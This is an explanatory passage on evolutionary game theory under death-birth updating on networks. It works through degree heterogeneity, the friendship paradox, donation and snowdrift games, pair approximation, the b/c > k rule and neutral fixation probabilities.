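# Death-birth updating on networks with unequal degrees: which strategy wins a two-strategy game

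## The network, the game and the death-birth step

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what others do. In its models, each player follows a strategy and receives a payoff, a number that measures how well the player does in its encounters with others. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators, so the mix of strategies shifts over time. The first models assumed a well-mixed population, where any player is equally likely to meet any other. In evolutionary graph theory, players occupy a network, where each one meets only its neighbours and its strategy can spread only to neighbouring places.

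A model of this kind also needs a rule for who replaces whom, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant place, with chances proportional to their fitness, a number that rises with payoff. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that when everyone has the same number of neighbours, death-birth updating can favour players who help others at a cost to themselves, but updating cannot favour them if the birth comes first. In most real networks, the number of neighbours varies, with some people having hundreds of contacts and others a handful. It took much longer to work out what death-birth updating does on such networks.

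### Degrees, and why neighbours have more of them

A network consists of N players and the links between them, each joining two players. Links run both ways and all count equally. A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has, and the degree distribution gives the share of players with each degree. The theory often uses two averages over all players, the mean degree m1, which is the average of k, and the mean squared degree m2, which is the average of k². m2 exceeds m1² by the variance of the degrees, which is zero only when every player has the same degree.

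The two-degree example is a network of 100 players, 50 with 2 neighbours and 50 with 10. Each player starts with as many loose link ends as its degree, and the ends are joined in random pairs. If this links a player to itself or twice to the same neighbour, the whole pairing starts again. The poorly connected players have 100 ends in total and the well-connected players have 500, which makes 300 links. The mean degree m1 is 6, and the mean squared degree m2 is the average of 4 and 100, or 52.

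If we pick a link at random and then one of its two ends at random, the player there has ten neighbours five times in six, because such players hold 500 of the 600 link ends, although they make up only half the population. The average degree of players chosen this way is called the neighbour degree. Here it is 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 2, or about 8.67. On any network, a player with k links holds k link ends and is therefore chosen k times as often as a player with one link, so the neighbour degree is m2/m1.

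Sociologists call this effect the friendship paradox because, on average, your friends have more friends than you do. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, trace it to Scott Feld's 1991 paper and also write the neighbour degree as m1 plus the variance divided by m1. In the two-degree example that is 6 + 16/6, again 8.67. Neighbour degree therefore exceeds mean degree whenever degrees differ, and the gap widens with their spread.

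A "random neighbour" can be chosen by picking a random link and taking the player at one end, or by picking a random player and then one of that player's neighbours. The average degree can differ between the two methods. Lee (2025), in *Friendship-paradox paradox*, shows that the averages agree when the degrees of linked players are uncorrelated, which holds in the two-degree example apart from small corrections for its finite size. They differ in Zachary's karate club, a social network of 34 people with a mean degree of 4.59. The average there is 7.77 over link ends and 9.61 over random neighbours of random members, because members with few ties tend to have them with the club's best-connected people. The friendship paradox is also about averages and need not hold for most individuals. In the two-degree example, any player's neighbours have about 8.67 links on average, so only the players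 with 2 links, who make up half the population, have neighbours better connected than themselves on average.

### Two strategies and their payoffs

Each player follows one of two strategies, A or B, and plays the same game with every neighbour. Four numbers describe the game:

| Payoff to | when the partner plays A | when the partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| an A player | R | S |
| a B player | T | P |

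Many papers call these entries a, b, c and d. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) uses R, S, T and P, which leaves b and c free for the donation game. In that game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. If A is cooperation, then R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. These payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators do better than two defectors but each cooperator would do better still by defecting. It is an especially simple one because switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff by exactly c, whatever the partner does.

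In the snowdrift game T is still greater than R, but S is greater than P. The name comes from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to each of them and clearing the road takes 2 units of effort. If both shovel, they split the work and get 3 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Staying in the car gives the higher payoff when nearly everyone shovels (4 against 3), and shoveling does when hardly anyone else shovels (2 against 0). Each strategy therefore does better than the other when it is rare, so both can persist. In a coordination game both inequalities are reversed (R > T and P > S), so each strategy is the best reply to itself.

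The matrix gives the payoff from one encounter, but a player on a network has one with each neighbour. Its averaged payoff is the mean of these payoffs, and its accumulated payoff is their sum. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert point out in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (2021) that there is no canonical choice between them, and the literature is split. Ohtsuki and colleagues sum payoffs, while Allen, Lippner and colleagues average them in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016). When degrees are unequal, the two measures can rank players differently. In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator with ten neighbours, four of whom cooperate, has an accumulated payoff of 4 × 5 − 10 × 1 = 10 and an averaged payoff of 1. A cooperator with two neighbours, one of whom cooperates, has a lower accumulated payoff, 3, but a higher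 averaged payoff, 1.5.

Payoff then has to become fitness. The usual formula is

fitness = 1 + δ × payoff,

where δ, the selection strength, sets how much the game matters. In *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, which applies the theory to cells in a tissue, the constant 1 stands for all the other contributions to fitness. With δ = 0 the game has no effect, and strategies spread or vanish by chance alone. The formula breaks down if δ is large and a payoff is negative enough, since fitness cannot fall below zero. McAvoy and colleagues prefer the exponential e^(δ × payoff), which is always positive, and they derive it from a handful of requirements, one of them being that adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff should change nobody's chances. For small δ the choice hardly matters: with δ = 0.1 and a payoff of 1, the first formula gives 1.1 and the second about 1.105.

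### One step, with numbers

Suppose the two-degree example is part of the way through a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, using averaged payoff. Every player has the same chance, 1 in 100, of dying in the next step. This time it is a defector with ten neighbours, four of them cooperators and six defectors. Their situations might look like this:

| Neighbours of the vacant place | Number | Cooperators among each one's own neighbours | Averaged payoff | Fitness |
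|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators with 10 neighbours | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Cooperator with 2 neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Defectors with 10 neighbours | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Defector with 2 neighbours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The cooperators' fitnesses add up to 3 × 1.10 + 1.15 = 4.45, and the defectors' to 5 × 1.10 + 1.00 = 6.50. The chance that a cooperator's offspring fills the place is therefore 4.45 out of 10.95, or 40.6 percent, compared with 40 percent if payoff made no difference. The offspring has its parent's strategy but takes over the dead player's position and all ten of its links, while the parent stays where it was. The network never changes, and the population stays at 100.

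So the game moved the odds by a little over half a percentage point. With δ = 0.01 the same arithmetic gives 40.07 percent. In general, if a share p of the vacancy's neighbours cooperate, then for small δ the chance that cooperation takes the place is approximately

p + δ × p(1 − p) × (mean payoff of those cooperators − mean payoff of those defectors).

Here the cooperators around the vacancy average 1.125 and the defectors 0.833. The outcome depends mostly on p, which reflects only how many neighbours there are of each kind, and payoff makes a small correction. If all ten neighbours had shared a strategy, p(1 − p) would have been zero and the game could not have affected this step.

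The neighbours of a vacant place compete to fill it, so any two rivals are two links apart through that place and often have no direct link to each other. The dead player's payoff doesn't affect the contest, but its strategy does slightly, because the neighbours earned their payoffs while it was alive. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore count it among the neighbours' partners in their calculations. Allen and colleagues base their exact theory on this comparison between players two steps apart. A cooperator has the advantage if it does better than the players it competes with for vacancies, and its help goes to its immediate neighbours.

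The death-birth step can also describe social imitation. A randomly chosen player drops its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, with more successful neighbours more likely to be copied. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) describes the rule this way, as imitation of a neighbour according to fitness. The arithmetic is the same as when a player dies and a neighbour's offspring takes its place. As a picture of human behaviour, the rule is odd because the player gives up its old strategy without first checking whether it was doing better than the neighbours' strategies.

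Birth-death updating reverses the order. A player reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. This procedure is sometimes called "death-birth" too, so it helps to check which event comes first before comparing results. Some authors, including McAvoy and colleagues, write "death-Birth" with a capital B to mark the step at which payoff counts, because in other versions payoff affects who dies.

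### What it means to win

Without mutation, the process on a connected network ends with one strategy taking over the whole population, which is called fixation. The fixation probability of A, ρA, is the chance that A reaches fixation starting from a single A player at a random node among N − 1 B players. ρB is defined the same way with A and B swapped.

The fixation probability of a single mutant can be compared with 1/N, its average value without selection. If δ is zero and all 100 players start with different surnames, which offspring inherit, eventually only one surname remains. The players' chances of having that surname add up to 1, so the average chance is 1/100. If ρA is greater than 1/N, selection favours the spread of A from a single mutant. A second test is whether ρA is greater than ρB. Allen and colleagues find that in the donation game under weak selection, cooperation passes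 both tests or neither. In other games the tests can disagree. A lone mutant in a coordination game does badly whichever strategy it has, because everyone around it plays the other one, so ρA and ρB can both be below 1/N while one is larger than the other.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, warn that these comparisons become unreliable when degrees differ, because a mutant's prospects then depend on where it lands and some places may receive mutants more often than others. The warning applies less to death-birth updating than to other rules. Every place falls vacant equally often, so if new strategies arise at birth, they are equally likely to appear anywhere. Allen and colleagues call uniform placement a natural assumption under this rule for this reason. With uniform placement, a mutant's average chance of taking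 over without selection is 1/N, although the chance can differ greatly from place to place.

The other sense of winning concerns games in which neither strategy drives out the other. A stable fraction is a share of the population to which a strategy returns after a small disturbance. In a large well-mixed population playing the snowdrift game above, the stable fraction of shovellers is two thirds. At that share, a shoveller earns an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3, and a driver who stays put earns the same, 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. If the share of shovellers rises slightly, staying put earns more than shovelling, and if it falls slightly, staying put earns less, so the share returns to two thirds. Stable fractions can also lie at the extremes. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, define a strategy as evolutionarily stable if it can resist invasion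 by a vanishingly small share of others, and the share of such a strategy returns to 1. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually removes one strategy from any mixture, but in a large population this can take so long that the stable fraction is the more informative quantity.

### Why selection has to be weak

Nearly all exact results about fixation on networks assume weak selection, with δ close to zero, mainly for computational reasons. In a well-mixed population of 100, the state of the game is the number of A players, so there are 101 possible states. On a network, the state also depends on which players use A, so 100 players have 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. The fixation probability from each state depends on the probabilities from the states one step away, which gives a system of equations with one unknown per state.

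There is probably no efficient method for approximating fixation probabilities in games on all networks. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016) proved in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* that such a method would imply P = NP, which means that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists do not believe this. The proofs use birth-death updating, so they do not strictly settle the death-birth case, but Allen and colleagues see the result as the barrier facing the whole field and give it as their reason for turning to weak selection.

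When δ is close to 0, the fixation probability is easier to calculate. It is approximately 1/N plus δ times a correction that depends only on how strategies drift around the network when payoff has no effect. For the donation game, it is enough to track pairs of players, and the two-degree example has 4,950 of them. The correction shows whether the game raises or lowers a mutant's chance of fixation. In the example, that chance stays near 1 in 100 for a single mutant with either strategy.

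Weak selection is often a fair description too. McAvoy and colleagues argue that an organism has many traits, so a change in one usually has little effect on its overall reproduction, and that much the same is true of a single new habit in a human community. They also give a standard counterexample, the peppered moth, whose dark form spread quickly after soot blackened its surroundings.

*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025) offers one way around the computational barrier. Its numerical method is efficient at any selection strength, provided that players often change strategy for reasons unrelated to payoff. In the paper's main model, players imitate by comparing payoffs in pairs. Conditions under which cooperation does well when changes unrelated to payoff are rare can favour defection when those changes are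 common.

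## From a well-mixed population to a network of equal degrees

### The well-mixed baseline

In a large well-mixed population, a single number describes the state of a two-strategy game: x, the share of players who follow A. An A player meets another A with chance x and a B with chance 1 − x, so its average payoff is Rx + S(1 − x). A B player averages Tx + P(1 − x). In the replicator equation, the growth of A depends on the gap between the two:

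dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)].

A spreads while the bracket is positive and declines while it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when either strategy is rare. The equation can describe the spread of genes or habits. According to the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), the equation follows if individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness, or if they imitate better-performing others with a probability proportional to the expected gain in payoff.

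R − T is A's advantage when nearly everyone plays A, and S − P is its advantage when nearly everyone plays B. If both are positive, A takes over from any mixed start, and if both are negative, B does. In the snowdrift game R − T is negative and S − P is positive, and the population settles where the bracket is zero, at

x* = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R).

In a coordination game the signs are reversed, and the same formula gives a tipping point, x*. A wins if its share starts above x*, and B wins if it starts below.

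In the donation game, R − T and S − P both equal −c. The equation becomes dx/dt = −c × x(1 − x), so cooperators die out from any starting mix of the two strategies, however large the benefit b. Cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often and so receive the same help, but only cooperators lose c by helping.

### When everyone is a neighbour of everyone else

Death-birth and birth-death updating both lead to this equation, in which selection strength δ affects only the speed. Let f_A and f_B be the average fitness of the two kinds of player, and f the average over everyone. If death comes first, the share of A rises when a B player dies, with chance 1 − x, and an A player takes its place, with chance x × f_A/f. If birth comes first, the share of A rises when an A player reproduces, with chance x × f_A/f, and its offspring replaces a B player, with chance 1 − x. The share of A is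 therefore equally likely to rise under either order, and the same holds for the chance that it falls. Hauert (2006), in *Social Dilemmas*, treats both as versions of the Moran process, a standard model in which one birth and one death at each step keep the population size constant.

In a finite population the orders differ slightly, because a player who has already died cannot compete for its own place. With 100 players that removes one competitor in a hundred. It makes no difference to which strategy has the higher fixation probability under weak selection. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, derived conditions for networks in which every player has the same total weight of links. On a complete network, where every player has a link to every other, their conditions for the two orders coincide: ρA is greater than ρB if

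(N − 2)R + N × S > N × T + (N − 2)P.

For the donation game, the critical ratio on a complete network takes only a few lines to find. Suppose n of the N players cooperate. A cooperator's N − 1 partners include n − 1 cooperators, so its averaged payoff is b(n − 1)/(N − 1) − c. A defector has n cooperating partners and averages bn/(N − 1). The cooperator is behind by

c + b/(N − 1),

whatever n is. It pays the cost, and it is also the one player who cannot receive its own help. For positive b and c the gap never closes, so selection never favours cooperation. Setting the gap to zero gives b/c = −(N − 1), which is the critical ratio (b/c)* for the complete network. It is −99 for 100 players and −2 for a triangle, the value Allen and colleagues report.

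A negative critical ratio means that selection can favour spite, which is harming others at a cost to oneself. If b is negative, each encounter harms the partner, and everyone except the spiteful player shares the damage. With 100 players, selection favours spite only if the harm done in an encounter is more than 99 times the cost to the spiteful player.

The effect of b/(N − 1) is small in a large population, but the cost remains. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, gives the fixation probability exactly to first order in δ. By this formula, a lone cooperator among 100 players has about a 0.95 percent chance of taking over when b = 5, c = 1, δ = 0.001 and payoffs are averaged, compared with 1 percent without selection.

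### A ring of players

The opposite extreme is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. The descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken block, because each offspring lands next to its parent. Only a death at the edge of the block can change its length, so we need to check only two cases, using accumulated payoff.

If the outermost cooperator dies, a cooperator and a defector compete for its place. The cooperator has two cooperating partners, counting the one that died, and has earned 2b − 2c. The defector has one and has earned b. If the outermost defector dies instead, the competing cooperator has one cooperating partner and has earned b − 2c, while the competing defector has none and has earned 0. In both cases the cooperator has earned b − 2c more than the defector, so the block of cooperators tends to grow if b/c is greater than 2.

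The exceptions occur when only one or two players of either kind remain. The competing cooperator then lacks its extra helper, so its payoff is 2c lower than the defector's. These cases hardly affect the threshold in a long ring, and Ohtsuki and colleagues confirm b/c > 2 for large rings by an exact calculation.

The cooperator at the edge does better here than in a complete network because its help goes mostly to other cooperators. Hauert points out that cooperators don't help the defectors they compete against, because rivals are not directly linked.

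### Why players with the same strategy end up together

When each player has three or more neighbours, a cooperator's descendants usually break up into scattered clusters, with far too many possible arrangements to follow one by one. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, tracking the strategies of linked pairs and inferring larger groupings from them. Their derivation assumes that every player has exactly k neighbours.

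q(A|B) is the chance that a given neighbour of a B player plays A, and q(A|A) is the same chance for a neighbour of an A player. Every A–B pair is also a B–A pair, so x and q(A|A) together determine all the other pair frequencies. The approximation assumes that once we know a player's strategy, knowing what another of the player's neighbours plays, two steps away, would not help us predict what a given neighbour plays. This holds exactly only on an infinite tree, which has no loops.

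To see how clustering arises, suppose for the moment that payoff has no effect, so that each neighbour of a vacant place is equally likely to fill it. Places then change from B to A as often as from A to B, because either change requires an A–B link. On average, x stays where it is. The number of A–A links, however, moves towards a balance:

- When an A offspring replaces a B player, one of its neighbours is certain to play A, namely its parent. Among the other k − 1 neighbours there are on average (k − 1) × q(A|B) A players. The change creates 1 + (k − 1) × q(A|B) links of the A–A kind.
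- When a B offspring replaces an A player, its parent plays B. The dead player had on average (k − 1) × q(A|A) A neighbours among the other k − 1, and that many A–A links disappear.

Since the two events are equally frequent, the number of A–A links stops changing when these amounts are equal:

(k − 1) × q(A|A) = 1 + (k − 1) × q(A|B).

Dividing by k − 1 gives q(A|A) − q(A|B) = 1/(k − 1). So at any value of x, the probability that a neighbour plays A is higher by 1/(k − 1) for an A player than for a B player. The 1 in the balance comes from the parent, which is always a neighbour of its offspring. The two probabilities are q(A|A) = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) and q(A|B) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1).

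Under weak selection, payoff changes x at a rate proportional to δ, whereas births and deaths rearrange the pairs at a rate that does not depend on δ. If δ is small enough, the clustering settles long before x has moved noticeably. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore treat the excess of 1/(k − 1) as always present while x slowly changes, which reduces the two-variable system to an equation for x alone.

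### The rule that b/c must exceed k

When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant place, the previous occupant was a neighbour of both and gave both the same help, so that help cancels out of the comparison. Each rival has k − 1 other neighbours. Among these, the cooperator has (k − 1) × q(A|A) cooperators and the defector has (k − 1) × q(A|B). By the balance above, the cooperator has exactly one more.

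Take k = 4 with half the players cooperating. The formulas give q(A|A) = 2/3 and q(A|B) = 1/3, so among its three other neighbours the cooperator has two helpers and the defector has one. The cooperator also pays c to each of its four neighbours. In accumulated payoff it leads by b − 4c. For general k, the lead is

b − kc,

and selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k. In words, a cooperator pays for k acts of help, and in return it has one more helper than its rival does. The fewer neighbours people have, the more that extra helper is worth compared with the bill.

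Every player has the same degree, so using averaged payoff would divide every payoff by k and leave the threshold unchanged. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their result to Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory. Under that rule, helping a relative can evolve if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r measures how closely the two are related. On a network of equal degrees, 1/k takes the place of r.

This comparison shows which way selection pushes, but not how far it changes a mutant's chance of taking over. For that, Ohtsuki and colleagues use a diffusion approximation, borrowed from population genetics, in which x moves like a particle with a slight push and a lot of random jitter. Per replacement, in the donation game, the average change in x is approximately

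δ × (k − 2)/((k − 1)N) × x(1 − x) × (b − kc),

and its variance is approximately

2(k − 2)/((k − 1)N²) × x(1 − x).

Let φ(x) be the chance that cooperation takes over from a share x. This chance must equal its own expected value after the next step, which gives the equation

0 = mean change × φ′(x) + ½ × variance × φ″(x).

When the two expressions go in, most of the factors cancel, and φ″/φ′ = −Nδ(b − kc). For small δ the solution that runs from φ(0) = 0 to φ(1) = 1 is

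φ(x) ≈ x + (Nδ/2) × x(1 − x) × (b − kc).

A single cooperator starts from x = 1/N, so in a large population its fixation probability is about 1/N + (δ/2)(b − kc). With N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, this probability is about 1.05 percent if b is 5 and about 0.95 percent if b is 3, compared with 1 percent without selection (δ = 0).

The threshold would be different if the test were only whether rare cooperators can increase. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an earlier lattice model by van Baalen and Rand, in which some sites are empty. Without migration, a few cooperators can invade in that model if b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1), which is about 5.3 for k = 4. Fixation probability also depends on what happens after invasion, including whether the defectors eventually disappear.

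The same calculation works for any two-strategy game. In a large population, a single A mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N if

(k² + 2k + 1)R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

With many neighbours, this condition approaches R + 2S > T + 2P, the one-third rule for well-mixed populations. Under this rule, selection favours a lone A mutant in a coordination game if the tipping point x* is below one third. ρA is greater than ρB if (k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P. This inequality gives more weight to payoffs between players with the same strategy than to payoffs between players with different strategies, especially when k is small.

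### The replicator equation on graphs

In 2006 Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, used the same clustering argument to find how the mix of strategies changes over time. For two strategies under death-birth updating, and apart from a constant that sets the speed, the result is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x) + h],

h = [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

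This is the well-mixed equation with one extra term, h, which does not depend on x. A network of equal degrees therefore adds the same amount to A's advantage whatever the mix of strategies. Games with more strategies have one such term for each pair i and j, [(k + 1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (k + 1)a_jj]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], where a_ij is the payoff to i against j. The formula requires k to be at least 3, since its denominator is zero on a ring, where k = 2.

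R and P have weight k + 1 because clustering makes players meet others with the same strategy more often than they would at random. Ohtsuki and Nowak call this the effect of assortativeness. S − T, which has a weight of only 1, is the A player's payoff minus the B player's when the two meet. They call its effect spite, since a strategy can also gain when its competitors earn little. As k grows, h shrinks roughly like (R − P)/k, and the equation approaches the well-mixed one.

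In the donation game, the bracket becomes h − c, which is positive exactly when b is greater than kc. For b = 5 and c = 1, the bracket is −1 in a well-mixed population, −0.57 at k = 10, zero at k = 5 and +0.4 at k = 4. The equation therefore gives the same threshold as the fixation probabilities, although it describes steady change in a very large population rather than the fate of one mutant.

Adding h to the bracket has the same effect as changing S to S + h and T to T − h in the payoff matrix, with R and P unchanged. Players still receive the original payoffs, but a well-mixed population with the altered payoffs would have the same dynamics, so the rules for well-mixed populations can be used to determine the outcome.

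### The snowdrift game on a network

Suppose getting home in the snowdrift game is worth b = 3 and clearing the road costs c = 2, so that R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. In a well-mixed population the bracket is 1 − 2x, so the stable fraction of cooperators is one half. On a network where every node has degree k, h = 2k/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] and the stable fraction is (1 + h)/2, capped at 1.

| Population | h | Altered S | Altered T | Stable fraction of cooperators |
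|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| k = 10 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 2.77 | 0.61 |
| k = 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| k = 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

At k = 4, the altered T of 2.2 is above R = 2, so a few defectors persist among the cooperators. At k = 3, the altered T is only 1.5, so shovelling is better against either kind of partner and defectors disappear. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that cooperation takes over completely whenever b/c exceeds (k² + 1)/(2k + 2), which is 1.25 for k = 3 and 1.7 for k = 4. Here b/c is 1.5, which exceeds the threshold for k = 3 but not for k = 4.

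They also show that under death-birth updating and weak selection, the stable fraction in this game is always higher on the network than in a well-mixed population. Hauert's simulations give some idea of what happens under stronger selection, since players on a lattice compete in proportion to payoff alone. In a group version of the snowdrift game, with payoffs that would lead to equal shares in a well-mixed population, more than 90 percent of the players on the lattice end up cooperating. He also found a tiny range of payoffs in which the lattice reduces cooperation, so the weak-selection result does not quite hold under strong selection.

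### Prisoner's dilemmas that end in a mixture, and coordination games

In the donation game, the gain from defecting is c whether the opponent cooperates or defects. In a general prisoner's dilemma, it is T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. Cooperation takes over if h is larger than both gains, and defection takes over if h is smaller than both. If h lies between the two gains, neither strategy can win from every starting point. This case can't arise in the donation game because the two gains are equal.

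Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example for k = 3, with payoffs R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, in which the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Defecting gains 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and h is 2. The average gain from defecting therefore exceeds h when cooperators are common, so defection spreads, and is less than h when they are rare, so cooperation spreads. The gain equals h at x = 1/2. In a well-mixed population, the same payoffs would lead to universal defection.

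If defecting instead gains more against defectors than against cooperators, there is a tipping point when h lies between the two gains. In another of their examples with k = 3, cooperation wins if more than five sevenths of the population cooperate at the start, and loses otherwise.

Their coordination game sets a good outcome against a safe one. Two A players get a each, two B players get 2 each, and in a mixed pair the A player gets 0 and the B player 1, with a between 1 and 3. If a is greater than 2, everyone would be better off if all played A, yet B is the safer choice for someone who has no idea what the partner will do. In a well-mixed population, A wins only if it starts above 2/(1 + a), which is always more than half. On the network, A needs less than half the population to win if

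a > (3k + 1)/(k + 1),

or 2.5 for k = 3 and 2.6 for k = 4. With a = 2.8 the tipping point falls from 0.53 in a well-mixed population to 0.45 at k = 4 and 0.38 at k = 3.

Clustering on the network helps the better convention only if that convention is better by some margin. At k = 3, h is positive only if a is greater than 2.25. With a = 2.1, universal A would still be better for everyone, but the tipping point rises from 0.65 to 0.69.

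The fixation probability ρA exceeds ρB exactly when A's tipping point lies below one half, which at k = 3 holds from a = 2.5 upwards. But a single A mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N only when a exceeds about 2.94. Between those values, selection works against a single mutant of either kind, though less strongly against A.

### How far these results reach

Chen called the original argument "clever, but nonrigorous" and supplied a proof for the donation game. It covers any connected network in which all N players have k neighbours, and replaces the threshold k with an exact one. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Strategic initial placement promotes evolution of cooperation on graphs*, write it as

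(b/c)* = k(N − 2) / (N − 2k).

For N = 100 this gives a threshold of 4.26 at k = 4 and 12.25 at k = 10. With N = 500, the threshold at k = 10 drops to about 10.4. The threshold is close to k when players have few neighbours in a large population, and it rises without limit as k increases towards N/2. If each player is linked to half the population or more, there is no positive threshold, and at k = N − 1 the formula gives −(N − 1), the value for the complete network.

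It also explains Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulation results. They placed one cooperator on rings, lattices and random networks of 100 or 500 players, with δ = 0.01, and counted how often cooperation took over in a million runs. They found that b/c > k was necessary but not sufficient, and that results for the larger populations were closer to the rule.

The exact critical ratio applies to a single cooperator anywhere on the network or to a group placed at random, but deliberate placement can change it. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak found that putting a second cooperator next to the first lowers the ratio, while scattering cooperators far apart can raise it. On some small networks, adding cooperators in certain places makes the ratio infinite. In large networks, the ratio approaches k from any starting arrangement.

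Short loops, such as triangles of mutual friends, break the main assumption of pair approximation, because two neighbours of a player may also be neighbours of each other. The donation-game threshold still holds, since Chen's proof does not exclude loops, but results for other games are less certain. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) calls the replicator equation on graphs a very good approximation for very large regular networks with negligible clustering, meaning few triangles. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of games played in groups, in which pair approximation worked on rings and random regular networks but was systematically inaccurate on other networks. The snowdrift fractions in the table are therefore best read as predictions for random networks of equal degrees, and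 only as a guide for lattices.

Weak selection also has two meanings here. The formula for φ(x) requires Nδ to be small, so that chance dominates and payoff makes only a small correction. The replicator equation on graphs requires δ to be small but Nδ to be large, or random drift would carry the population away from its stable fraction. The replicator conditions are hard to meet in a population of 100, where δ must be well above 0.01 and well below 1. With a million players, δ = 0.001 meets them easily.

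Chen (2020) proved in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* that strategy shares follow a replicator equation in this range. For the donation game with averaged payoffs on large random networks of equal degree, he obtained exactly the expected form, with growth proportional to (b/k − c) × x(1 − x). For other games, he proved convergence to an equation of the same general form, but its constants depend on how random walks meet on the particular network. He did not recover Ohtsuki and Nowak's explicit h for all payoffs.

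The remaining assumption is that all degrees are equal. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated random networks with varying degrees and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. With k as the average degree, b/c > k still described the results fairly well, though less well on the scale-free networks, probably because their degrees vary more. Based on these results, Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that their equation extends to many networks of unequal degrees, but said they could not prove it.

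Chen's 2020 theorem confirms part of the conjecture. It shows that a replicator equation holds on many networks with unequal degrees, provided that no player's degree grows out of proportion to the average as the network gets larger. But the theorem leaves the constants implicit, and Chen writes that how average degree would enter them is still unclear. The conjecture would put the critical ratio in the two-degree example near 6, the mean degree, but his proof does not determine whether this is right.

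## Why well-connected players spread their strategy more, even without selection

When δ is zero, payoff has no effect on fitness, and each neighbour of a vacant place is equally likely to fill it. Death-birth updating then becomes the voter model, in which a randomly chosen voter adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) treats weak selection as a first-order correction to the voter model, so any result about a game under weak selection builds on the δ = 0 case. In that case, if all degrees are equal, the share of A is as likely to rise as to fall, and every player has a 1/N chance of spreading its strategy to the whole population. Neither is true in general when degrees differ.

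### The plain share drifts

Suppose that in the two-degree example all 50 players with ten neighbours follow A and all 50 players with two neighbours follow B. The next player to die is equally likely to come from either group. In both cases, each of its neighbours has a chance of about 5/6 of being a ten-neighbour player, who plays A. An A player replaces a B player with chance 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12, and a B player replaces an A player with chance 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The number of A players therefore rises by 1/3 on average in this step, even though the game has no effect.

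The degree-weighted frequency of A, written ω, is the share of all link ends that belong to A players. It starts at 500/600, or 5/6. When a player with two neighbours switches to A, ω rises by 2/600, and when a player with ten neighbours switches to B, ω falls by 10/600. The average change is

5/12 × 2/600 − 1/12 × 10/600 = 0.

Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, prove that this balance holds on every network and for every arrangement of the two strategies. Take a link between an A player with k neighbours and a B player with l neighbours. The B player dies with chance 1/N, and this particular A neighbour fills the place with chance 1/l. If that happens, ω rises by l/(N m1), because there are N m1 link ends in total. The average gain through this link is therefore

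1/N × 1/l × l/(N m1) = 1/(N² m1).

The degree l cancels. If the A player dies instead, k cancels in the same way and the average loss is also 1/(N² m1). Links between players with the same strategy have no effect, so the expected value of ω stays constant.

### The chance of taking over from a given position

The process ends with ω at 1 if A takes over and at 0 if B does. The expected final value of ω is therefore the probability that A takes over, and since the expected value never changes, this probability equals ω at the start. A single mutant with k neighbours holds k of the N m1 link ends, so its neutral fixation probability is

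k/(N m1).

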